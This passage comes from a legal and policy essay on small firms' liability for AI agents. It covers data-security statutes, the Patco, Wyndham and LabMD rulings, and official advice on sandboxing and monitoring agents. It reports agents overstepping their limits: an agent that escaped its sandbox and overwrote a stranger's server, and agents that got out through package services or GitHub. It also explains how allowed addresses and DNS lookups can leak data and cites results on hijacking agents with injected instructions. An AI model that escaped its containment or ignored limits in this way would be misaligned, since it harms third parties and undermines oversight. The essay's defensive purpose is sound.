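Courts still have good reasons not to demand a large laboratory's precautions from everyone. If they treated a full-time security team as the minimum, a large company could spread the cost over thousands of runs, while a new competitor might have to stop testing its software. Dentists would have fewer suppliers, and some of those left might test less. Charities and small public bodies could lose access to useful agents.

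The argument is stronger for defensive security work, because a rule that stopped such work could make strangers less safe. Criminals will keep using offensive-capable models even if a court raises the standard of care. A three-person consultancy may find a serious flaw in software that no large security firm has examined. Hosted services can also hinder legitimate defense, as Hugging Face's staff found when analyzing the attack.

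Nobody seems to have measured how much defensive security work comes from small teams or how much of it a strict standard would prevent. But a court can account for the lost work without lowering the standard for small firms, by counting it as part of the burden of a precaution, as the Sedona Conference does with other lost benefits. That might excuse a consultancy for not buying an expensive monitor that interrupts half its tests, but it would not excuse leaving open a connection that the tests do not need.

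### Choosing a safer agent

The wholesaler loses the same $60,000 whether the agent belongs to a large company or a small one. A lower standard of care for small deployers would make victims like the wholesaler subsidize them, and the standard would be lowest for the firms least able to pay for the damage.

The software company also had alternatives. Munby told Miss Smee to move if she could not afford her roof, and a court could tell a deployer to use a hosted service or a weaker agent if it cannot afford to contain a powerful one. The deployer may give up very little by switching. Mythos 5.1 was far better than Mythos 5 at staying within the sandbox in Anthropic's simulated office jobs, so a newer model can be safer without being weaker. OpenAI's findings on its normal product settings also support using a hosted service with its safeguards on.

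A hosted service solves only part of the problem, however. PocketOS used a commercial coding tool with its safeguards on and still lost its database. A hosted model's commands may also run on the deployer's machine, where the deployer still controls the internet connection and the credentials. For security testing, the service's filters may block the whole job, and a weaker agent may miss flaws that a criminal's stronger one would find.

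A small firm that needs a powerful agent for such a test could apply for approved access to a less restricted model, though it would still have to contain the agent. It could also hire a testing company, or run a shorter test on a weekday with a programmer present. If none of these is practical, the firm may have to give up the test, and a court should count that as a loss. The dental-software company did not face that choice, because it could have run the same agent on the same weekend with the connection closed.

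## Using statutes, safe harbors and data-security rulings

Judges make little allowance for a small firm's lack of money, but legislators and regulators often do. Several American data-security laws require less of small organizations, and a few protect firms that follow a recognized set of practices. If a firm breaks such a law, that can help prove negligence, and if it complies, that can help its defense. In the wholesaler's case, the effect of either would depend on whom the lawmakers meant to protect and from what kind of harm.

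### Breaking a safety statute

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute is itself a breach of the standard of care, so the jury need not decide what a reasonable person would have done. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy traveling after dark without the lights New York law required. Judge Cardozo held that driving without them was negligence, not merely evidence of it. The missing lights still had to be a cause of the accident. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence, or as a presumption that the defendant can rebut.

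Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the doctrine applies only if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it was designed to protect. An English case, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), shows how strict the first condition can be. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading among animals, so the owner of the sheep could not use it to recover for drowning.

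A claimant who relies on a data-security law against a deployer will often face the same objection. For example, if the dental-software company had broken a rule about protecting patients' records, that would not be negligence per se toward a wholesaler whose orders the company's agent overwrote.

A data-security rule can inform the standard of care even when nobody can sue under the rule itself. In *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014), the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed this use of the federal health-privacy rules in a patient's negligence claim.

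### Obeying a statute

Complying with a statute rarely defeats a negligence claim. A driver going 55 miles an hour on an icy road may be careless even if that is the speed limit, because the legislature set the limit for ordinary conditions. The Restatement applies the same reasoning to safety statutes generally. A statute sets a minimum, and a jury can find that a reasonable person would have done more.

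The objection is stronger for AI agents because most of the relevant laws predate the danger. A firm could comply fully with a 2019 security statute and still give an unfiltered agent an open connection.

A legislature can decide otherwise by passing a safe harbor, a rule that protects an organization from some liability if it followed a named set of practices. The amount of protection varies widely.

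### Security laws that scale with size

The table compares five laws. The Safeguards Rule is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulation for financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, covers health providers, insurers and contractors that handle electronic patient information for them. New York's SHIELD Act covers anyone who holds certain private data about the state's residents. The Texas and Ohio laws are safe harbors, so firms can choose whether to meet their conditions.

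| Law | Size threshold | What the firm must do | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Rule | Lighter duties for a firm with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers | Keep a written security program suited to its size, activities and data. Below the threshold, it can skip the written risk assessment, the testing or continuous-monitoring requirement, the written incident plan and the annual report to its board | None from lawsuits |
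| HIPAA Security Rule | None | Take reasonable and appropriate measures, considering its size, capabilities, costs and risks. Review records of system activity regularly | None from lawsuits, but regulators must consider a year of recognized security practices when setting penalties |
| New York SHIELD Act | Fewer than 50 employees, under $3 million in revenue in each of the last three years, or under $5 million in assets | Keep reasonable safeguards. A small business can suit them to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data | No safe harbor, but only the attorney general can enforce the security duty |
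| Texas SB 2610 | Fewer than 250 employees, with tiers at 20 and 100 | Maintain a security program that meets the requirements for its tier | No punitive damages after a data breach |
| Ohio safe harbor (2018) | None | Maintain a written program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, scaled to its size, its resources and the cost of tools | A defense to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach |

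The Safeguards Rule has the most sensible threshold because it counts the people whose information a firm holds, which is a better guide to the harm the firm could do than the number of people it employs. A three-person mortgage broker with 50,000 customer files gets no exemption. Headcount is easier to check, but a rule for AI agents based on it would treat a three-person florist the same as a three-person hacking consultancy.

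Texas sets its requirements by headcount. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 542. Cybersecurity Program* (2025) requires a business with fewer than 20 employees to meet "simplified requirements," including password policies and staff training. A business with 20 to 99 employees must also meet the first group of the Center for Internet Security's controls, a widely used list of basic precautions. One with 100 to 249 must comply with a full framework, such as one from NIST. The dental-software company, with exactly 20 people, would be in the middle tier, but would move to the lowest tier if one programmer quit.

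The drafting leaves some doubt about this because a separate clause requires every program to conform to a recognized framework, with no exception for small businesses. Reading that clause literally would make the lower tiers nearly pointless. A court would probably follow the tiers instead, but a cautious firm with 15 employees might not want to depend on that.

The Texas protection is also narrow. It bars punitive damages, which Texas calls exemplary damages. Those punish especially bad conduct, so the bar makes no difference in a case of ordinary carelessness, and the victim can still recover its actual loss. The chapter also leaves existing common-law duties unchanged, so a firm that qualifies can still be negligent.

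Texas modeled its law on statutes in states such as Ohio and Utah, according to Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses*. Ohio's law is much more generous because a business that proves it met the conditions can defeat the whole tort claim. It also takes the business's resources into account, which negligence law mostly does not. Mondaq adds that claimants' lawyers now sue small and midsize firms even over breaches that affected relatively few people, which makes these protections more valuable.

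Neither safe harbor would protect the dental-software company from a claim by the wholesaler. Both apply to breaches of personal information that a business holds, and the agent broke into somebody else's server. If the agent had stolen the wholesaler's customer list, the wholesaler might have needed a safe harbor against claims by its own customers.

These laws may even encourage the kind of test that caused the harm. The Safeguards Rule requires larger holders of data to run a penetration test every year unless they monitor their systems continuously. A small lender could now give that job to an agent, and the rule contains no instructions for keeping the test away from other people's machines.

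### The bank that did not read its alerts

Three court rulings on data security are more useful for agent monitoring than any of these statutes. The first is the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). Over several days in May 2009, thieves used the login details of Patco, a small Maine builder, to order six payments totaling $588,851 from its account at Ocean Bank, a community bank. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, and Patco lost about $345,000.

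The bank's software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Patco's scores had normally ranged from 10 to 214, but the first fraudulent payment scored 790. It came from an unfamiliar device and address, and the money went to people Patco had never paid. Nobody at the bank reviewed the scores or called Patco. Patco discovered the fraud six days later, when one of its owners opened a letter about payments that had bounced. He called the bank the next morning, but the bank still began processing that day's fraudulent payment before blocking part of it.

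A high score was supposed to trigger extra security questions. But in 2008 the bank had lowered the dollar amount that triggered those questions from $100,000 to $1, so customers had to answer them for every payment. Asking the questions so often gave thieves more chances to record the answers, and a payment that scored 790 led to the same questions as an ordinary payroll payment.

The court held that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable because of the "collective failures taken as a whole, rather than any single failure." The bank's small size did not help it, because other New England community banks commonly reviewed suspicious payments by hand or checked them with the customer. Its login technology fully complied with federal guidance, as Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out, but that did not help it either.

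The court in *Patco* applied a commercial statute on electronic payments and dismissed the negligence claim because that statute set its own standard of care, so the case is not a negligence precedent. The bank also owed duties to its customer that a deployer does not owe to a stranger. Even so, the facts closely resemble OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and a court deciding a negligence claim could easily reason the same way.

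The lesson for a deployer is that an alert should lead to some action. New England Biz Law Update (2012) quotes a lawyer's advice that banks should either have staff watch the alerts or, more cheaply, send them to customers automatically. A deployer usually cannot warn a stranger whose machine its agent is about to enter, so the inexpensive equivalent is to pause the agent automatically until someone approves the next step.

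The scores also show why a fixed alarm level can fail. The software's high-risk threshold was 750, and two of the fraudulent payments scored 720 and 563. An alarm set at 750 would have missed both, though each score was more than double Patco's previous maximum. A deployer could compare an agent's activity with its normal activity on similar tasks. An agent that usually contacts two addresses and suddenly contacts 40 deserves attention even if none of the 40 is on a list of dangerous sites.

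Approvals can have a similar problem to the security questions. A programmer who has to approve every command soon does it out of habit and gives a dangerous command no more attention than a harmless one. This is another reason to ask for approval only when the address is new.

Going without a monitor may be no safer for a firm than buying one and ignoring it. In *Patco*, the court stressed that the bank could review suspicious payments but failed to do so. But a bank without the software would have had to explain why it lacked a tool that many of its competitors used. A deployer without monitoring would face the same question if a suitable tool were cheap and reliable.

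### Fair notice from a cost-benefit test

A deployer may complain that no law required it to restrict an agent's connection. Wyndham, a hotel company, argued something similar before the Third Circuit in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken payment-card details for more than 619,000 customers. The FTC estimated the fraud losses at $10.6 million or more and sued under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair business practices.

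According to the FTC's complaint, Wyndham stored card details in readable text and let a hotel use "micros" as both username and password. It did not use firewalls to separate the hotels' systems from its corporate network and the internet, and it did not restrict outside suppliers' connections to specified internet addresses. Wyndham did not notice the second attack for about two months, although the hackers used the same malicious software as in the first. It learned of that attack from customers' complaints and of the third from a credit card company.

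Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of which precautions the FTC required. The court replied that Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute meant, not of every security practice the agency had in mind. Under Section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* quotes the court describing this test as "a cost-benefit analysis" that considers, among other things, how likely and how large the harm is. The test is close to the Hand formula, and the court thought a business could work out that practices like those alleged against Wyndham might fail it.

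The ruling came before any trial, so the court assumed that the FTC's allegations were true. Wyndham's case was also unusually weak. National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies* explains that the complaint described a company with essentially no security, and that the court found that Wyndham was on notice at least after the second attack. The FTC had also published a guide to protecting personal information and brought similar cases against other companies.

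The wholesaler could not sue under Section 5, because only the FTC enforces it. Most charities and public bodies also fall outside the FTC's authority. But the reasoning would be useful in a negligence case. A deployer that could have weighed an obvious danger against a cheap precaution can be careless without breaking any rule that mentions AI agents.

Wyndham had less excuse for the third attack on its systems because it had already suffered a second. A deployer that logged near misses and ignored them would likewise have a weaker defense. Without a log, though, it may learn about a break-in from the victim, as Wyndham did.

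### An order too vague to enforce

The FTC did worse against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), somebody installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program used mainly for music, on the billing manager's computer around 2005, against company policy. The program exposed her documents folder to a network with millions of users. From July 2007 to May 2008, the folder held a file with personal information on 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

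The FTC decided that LabMD's security was unreasonable and ordered it to set up a comprehensive security program. The laboratory had already stopped operating and had almost no assets when the FTC issued the order, which was to last at least 20 years.

The appeals court canceled the order. It assumed, without deciding, that careless data security could be an unfair practice, but objected that the order prohibited nothing in particular and instead required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness." A company that disobeys such an order can face contempt of court, which the FTC must prove by clear and convincing evidence. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), the court thought the FTC could never meet that burden with such a vague standard. Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* notes that what counts as reasonable would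 also keep changing, so the company's obligations could depend on when the FTC went back to court.

*LabMD* is compatible with *Wyndham* and left the reasonable-care standard in place. The order in *LabMD* would have governed a company's future conduct for two decades under threat of contempt, whereas a jury in a negligence case looks back at one set of facts and decides what is more likely than not. The court did not base its decision on the laboratory's size, so the case does not support a lower standard for small firms.

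The decision is more helpful as a guide to writing rules. *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018), by Ropes & Gray, which represented LabMD, gives the example of an order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. Anyone could check whether LabMD had obeyed such an order. A deployer's own rules should be equally specific. "Staff will monitor agents appropriately" gives a programmer little help, but a programmer can follow, and a manager can check, a rule such as "No agent starts until its firewall blocks every address not on the job's list."

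A specific rule also needs something to enforce it. LabMD's policy already prohibited LimeWire, and its security program included firewalls, training and network monitoring. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the laboratory had neither prevented employees from installing unnecessary programs nor adequately reviewed its activity records. A written instruction telling an agent not to use a connection has the same weakness if the connection remains open.

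### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado came closest to imposing a duty of reasonable care on organizations that deploy AI, but the duty never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as hiring or lending. If the attorney general sued, a court would have presumed that a company that complied with the law had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise.

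The 2024 law had an exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees. According to JD Supra, the deployer also could not train the system on its own data, had to use it as the developer intended, and had to make certain information from the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* explains that a deployer that qualified could skip the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the website notices, but the duty of reasonable care still applied. That is a sensible way to treat small firms, since writing an impact assessment costs them proportionately more than avoiding discrimination does.

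A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's original AI Act on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The original law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. As of early December 2026, Colorado deployers therefore have no duties under either law.

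The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A deployer must tell people that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, explain the technology's role. It must also let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a person to reconsider the decision. The statute has no general exemption for small deployers.

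This would be irrelevant to the wholesaler's claim because the agent made no decision about an individual and the statute excludes activities involving cybersecurity technology. It also excludes routine scheduling, so it would probably not cover the company's dental software either. Only the attorney general can enforce it, often after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The statute provides, twice, that compliance is no defense to a violation of other law.

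### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties that look much more like agent monitoring. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Small companies face lower maximum fines but have no general exemption from these duties.

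However, they apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The main list covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. An agent that controls a town's water supply could qualify, but one that looks for flaws in appointment software almost certainly would not, no matter how dangerous it is to people outside the organization.

Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the EU AI Act. The European Commission had proposed that the duties for the main list start no later than December 2027. An American jury could treat Article 26 as evidence that logs and trained overseers are feasible, but the wholesaler would have to persuade the judge that a foreign rule for hiring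 software is relevant to a security test.

### Laws on frontier models

Laws on the most powerful AI models do not cover most small deployers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A twenty-person firm that downloads such a model, or spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards, has itself used far less computing than that.

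New York's RAISE Act is similar. While the bill was pending, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described it as focused on models that take vast computing or financial resources to develop. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also focus on those who build or heavily modify them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who retrains another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

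An AI Frontiers article warns that a patchwork of state laws will burden small companies without compliance teams, and that regulators may target them disproportionately. That is a fair concern for small developers, but the problem for small deployers is that these laws give them almost no guidance on running an agent safely. The article also describes SB 813, a California proposal to protect AI developers from some liability claims if they meet outside standards. That proposal was also for developers, and no state seems to have created a safe harbor for organizations that run agents.

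### Strangers whose systems an agent attacks

Data-security law mostly concerns information that people have entrusted to a business. Offit Kurman's *AI, Data Breaches, and an Old Lesson from the Law of Bailment* compares such a business to a warehouse owner, who must take reasonable care of other people's goods. The article begins with the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the questions it recommends to company lawyers cover only the data a company holds and the threats to its own systems, not what the company's agents might do to others.

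The wholesaler had not entrusted anything to the dental-software company, so a negligence per se claim by the wholesaler under most of the laws in this area would fail the test in *Gorris v. Scott*.

Anti-hacking statutes protect strangers' computers, but they generally require intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentional* access without authorization, and the company believed its agent was attacking the company's own software. The company would be in a much worse position if a programmer had checked the log on Saturday, realized the agent was inside a stranger's server, and let it continue.

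The wholesaler could still use data-security law as evidence of what small firms can manage. The controls that Texas sets for businesses with 20 to 99 employees include a server firewall, so a twenty-person company would find it harder to argue that it couldn't manage one. The company could answer that a basic server firewall may block only incoming traffic, while its agent's traffic was outgoing. A jury would then have to decide whether a company that knew how to block incoming traffic should have thought to block outgoing traffic before telling an agent to attack.

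## Setting a baseline for sandboxing and monitoring

No American statute specifies how a small deployer should contain an agent. The most specific guidance comes from government cybersecurity agencies, and it is voluntary and mostly less than a year old.

### What the agencies advise

The broadest document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It tells organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would rule out the dental-software company's test. Other official advice is less strict. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects some organizations to look for vulnerabilities with AI and asks them to do it in a controlled environment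 with limited access, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

On August 20, 2026, after the summer's incidents, the NCSC published interim advice on agents, which formal guidance will later replace. The interim advice is probably the most useful official advice for a small firm. ICAEW, the British accountants' professional body, summarized it for members in its *Cyber roundup* (2026) and describes it as meant for small and medium-sized organizations as well as large ones.

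The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA followed in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The ten practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers." gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices emphasize unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. A security testing firm is therefore much closer to the intended audience than a florist is.

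NIST has not finished its more detailed controls for agents, so a claimant cannot yet point to them. It plans "control overlays," which select items from its catalog of security controls and adapt them to one kind of system. Two would cover agents working alone and in groups. As of October 20, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposals, and NIST had released an outline only for predictive AI. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

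The eight steps below combine this advice with lessons from the negligence cases. Recommendations attributed to an agency are official advice. Statements about what a court could demand are inferences, because no appellate court appears to have applied any of this guidance to a deployer.

### Step 1: List what the agent can reach

The NCSC wants deployers to consider the machine the agent runs on, what the agent can do there, its network connections, its credentials and any data it can access. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that every key, login session and access grant counts.

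Searching the agent's files takes longer than writing the list from memory, but it finds more. Forgotten items led to the damage at both PocketOS and the wholesaler. Free tools look for passwords and tokens, and an ordinary text search finds addresses, but somebody still has to check who owns each address today. The first sign of an incomplete list is usually an agent using an account or contacting a machine that isn't on it.

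Read-only access belongs on the list too. Heaton points out that an agent can leak data without changing anything if it can see private information, read outside content and connect to the internet. A malicious web page can contain instructions for the agent to put the private data into the next web address it visits.

A court could demand this step from any deployer, because it costs little and every later precaution depends on it.

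### Step 2: Classify the run

The NCSC advises organizations to decide how much freedom an agent needs before choosing controls. A person can approve each action in advance, watch and intervene, or leave the agent alone. Advance approval suits rare actions that are hard to undo, and watching suits longer jobs. Leaving the agent alone is reasonable only if its mistakes would be small or easy to reverse.

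Organizations should classify each run separately, since the same model can sort invoices in one run and attack software in the next. Classifications usually fail gradually, as somebody adds a tool or widens a permission and the job no longer fits its classification. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance and email, whose permissions the organization checked only when the agent started. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use the agent to approve payments. Comparing the agent's current permissions with the written classification would reveal the problem.

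### Step 3: Choose the containment

According to Heaton, the NCSC describes four levels of network access:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

Level 4 gives the most protection but requires an open-weight model and a machine powerful enough to run it. Level 3 works with a hosted model if everything else the job needs is already in the sandbox. Level 2 suits agents that must download software or use an outside account. The NCSC's default is to block everything and then allow what the task requires, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of allowed destinations "where possible." A court could demand at least Level 2 for any agent that runs commands, because a default-deny list closely resembles the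 radios that tug owners were held liable for not providing in *The T.J. Hooper*.

The agent's machine also needs a boundary. A container, which separates programs on one computer, starts quickly but shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. For this reason, the coding-agent company Cognition urged NIST to prefer virtual machines, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). An escape from the sandbox may show up as an unfamiliar process on the host computer or as network traffic that the sandbox did not record.

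#### Telling an agent that it has no internet access

An agent told not to use a network connection can still use it, because the instruction is only part of the text the model reads, and the network carries whatever the model sends. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to reach their objectives. On a long run, the software may also shorten the agent's earlier context and drop the instruction altogether, which is why the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions. The NCSC also says "do not rely on prompting alone," as quoted by Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

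Wrongly telling an agent that it is offline can make matters worse. Irregular's incidents suggest that the agent then has reason to assume any machine it finds is part of the exercise. Clear limits on scope are still worth writing because they take little effort and sometimes work, but a deployer who took no other precaution would have little evidence of reasonable care to show a jury.

#### How an approved address becomes a way out

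An approved address can belong to a service that forwards requests elsewhere, like the package service OpenAI's agents exploited. It can also belong to a site where anyone can post, like GitHub and the file-transfer service that AISI's agents used. The address may also have changed hands since someone approved it. Even the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses can carry data out if the firewall passes them along.

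For services like GitHub, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet and can distinguish between different kinds of requests to the service. It could let downloads through and hold uploads until a person approves them. A proxy takes more work than a list and can block legitimate requests. It can also have flaws, so the deployer should log the proxy's outgoing traffic as well as the agent's. Signs of trouble include large uploads, posts from an account nobody recognizes, and a package server contacting sites unrelated to packages.

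### Step 4: Choose the monitoring

The cheapest option is to keep a log and read it later. This can help with repairs and future runs, but it cannot stop anything, and a firm that never reads the log won't learn from it that something went wrong. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found that a US federal agency that had suffered an intrusion had not continuously reviewed the alerts from its security software. If a well-funded agency can neglect its alerts, a firm with no security staff should not expect to read thousands of lines of agent activity. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agent logs are often long and repetitive, which makes the important lines hard to find.

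Simple automatic rules are better value. A program can pause an agent that contacts a new address, tries to delete many records, uses a credential for the first time or uploads an unusual amount of data. These rules miss harmful actions that look routine. A second AI model that reads the agent's actions may catch more. However, the Technology Policy Institute found that organizations advising NIST considered continuous monitoring essential but immature. A person understands context best, but gets tired and may be too slow.

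The six agencies recommend live monitoring, as well as human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, including outgoing network connections. A court could require automatic pauses when the agent is dangerous and the rules are simple. It would have less reason to require a particular AI monitor.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. A month without alerts may mean that the agent behaved well, or that the alerts go to someone who has left the organization. Sending a harmless test alert and timing the response takes a few minutes and shows whether anyone is acting on the alerts.

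### Step 5: Name who can stop the agent

The NCSC's May advice, as Greenberg reports it, was to decide who is responsible before connecting an agent to real systems or data, and to make sure those people can intervene. One named person is enough for a job during office hours. Overnight runs need a rota or software that can stop the run automatically, because the person in charge will be asleep.

Ending the agent's program may not be enough to stop the agent. According to Turner, the NCSC also wants organizations to be able to quickly cut the agent's network access and its communication with the model. For a small firm, that means writing down which firewall rule to change, which model key to cancel and which credentials to revoke. Customers of a hosted agent should find out how to shut it off before they buy it.

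The arrangement fails if the named person cannot log in or thinks the director has to agree first. A ten-minute drill will reveal either problem. Naming someone is almost no burden, so a court could demand it in every case. A claimant could cite OpenAI's missed warnings as a vivid example of what happens without clear authority.

The NCSC also suggests running experiments during office hours first and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have worked, but the dental-software company did this in the wrong order.

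### Step 6: Test the setup

The minimum test is to start the sandbox without the agent and try to open a harmless outside website. The attempt should fail, the log should record it, and someone should receive an alert. A script can repeat the test before every run. The test catches an open connection but not a subtle flaw in the proxy.

Having an agent try to break out of its sandbox finds more weaknesses, but it also creates some of the danger being tested for. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI, using AI only where it could not harm critical systems if it went out of scope. They also tell organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

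Passing a security test once is weak evidence that an agent is secure. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, researchers hid malicious instructions in data that an agent read while doing ordinary tasks. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the researchers tried each attack 25 times. In one simulated office, attacks designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best standard attack. The model is long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Repeated testing still matters, though, because an agent can respond differently to the same material each time.

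A small firm cannot reproduce that research, and a court could not reasonably expect it to. However, a court could expect a firm running an attacking agent to repeat the connection test before every run, as Anthropic requires of its outside testers. The official advice is less exact, since the NCSC tells organizations only to validate their configurations regularly.

### Step 7: Keep records

Useful records include the instructions, the model's exact version, the agent's permissions, the firewall settings, each command and connection, and the name of anyone who approved an exception. ASD's ACSC and its partners say agents should not be able to write to their own logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. The simplest way to protect the logs is to send a copy to a separate account as the agent works.

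Keeping complete logs makes an investigation easier, but they take up space and can preserve other people's passwords and private data. Keeping only network connections and commands takes less space but may not show why the agent acted. Since Anthropic's oldest incident went undiscovered for about seven months, keeping logs of security tests for at least a year seems sensible, though no agency has set that period for small deployers.

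Missing records tend to show up as gaps in time, or as connections that appear in the firewall's log but not in the agent's. The six agencies therefore recommend comparing independent sources.

NIST, NSA and CISA also want organizations to define near misses, which are events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A blocked attempt to reach a stranger's machine would often qualify.

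### Step 8: Review when the model changes

A deployer should return to the first step whenever an agent gets a new model, tool, task or permission. Reviewing at each change is more precise than reviewing on fixed dates, but a hosted service may replace the model without the customer noticing. Scheduled reviews eventually catch such a replacement. A firm that uses hosted agents probably needs both kinds of review, and should ask its supplier to announce changes.

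ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend starting with little autonomy, increasing it gradually and reducing it again after failures. A sudden rise in blocked connections after a switch of models is a good reason to reduce autonomy. Given AISI's experience with open internet access, a court could ask a deployer when it last carried out a review.

### Three tiers and what they cost

The tiers below are a proposal and do not come from any agency. A run's tier depends on what the model can do, what it can reach and which safeguards remain. If parts of a run fit different tiers, the whole run belongs in the highest of them.

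The six agencies don't estimate what it would cost to follow their advice. The hours here are rough estimates for someone who already knows how to manage cloud machines, priced at $100 an hour. The resulting costs exclude running the agent and renting a small machine for the proxy, which might add a few hundred dollars a year.

| Tier | Runs that belong in it | Setup | Upkeep | First-year staff cost |
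|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosted model with its safeguards on, a few business accounts, no command line, and approval for anything hard to undo | 4 hours | 1 hour a month | $1,600 |
| 2 | Agent can run commands, change live data or use powerful credentials, or runs on an open-weight model | 24 hours | 3 hours a month | $6,000 |
| 3 | Agent has orders to attack software, or is offensive-capable with safeguards relaxed or removed, or can reach equipment that could injure people | As Tier 2, plus 6 hours for each test | As Tier 2, plus about 2 hours of approvals for each test | $6,000, plus $800 for each test |

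An occasional user can spend much less. The dental-software company needed one closed machine with two allowed addresses, which might have taken an hour to set up and check. Paying someone just to watch a 15.4-hour run, the median length for GPT-6.2 Astra, would cost about $1,540, more than nine times the $168 bill for the model. The two hours of approvals in Tier 3 would cost $200.

The next table separates official advice from an inference about what a court could require. The inference is based on how serious the danger is and how affordable, reliable and effective the precaution would be.

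| Precaution | Official advice? | Could a court demand it in Tier 1? | In Tier 2? | In Tier 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account with narrow permissions | Yes | Probably, if the product allows it | Probably | Probably |
| Default-deny network list | Yes, where possible | Only if the customer controls the network | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Isolated machine | Yes | Unlikely, because the supplier runs it | Probably | Almost certainly |
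| Automatic pause or approval for new addresses | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably |
| Person available throughout the run | Yes, for higher-risk uses | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably, unless the sandbox is fully closed |
| AI model that monitors behavior | Only as one option | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
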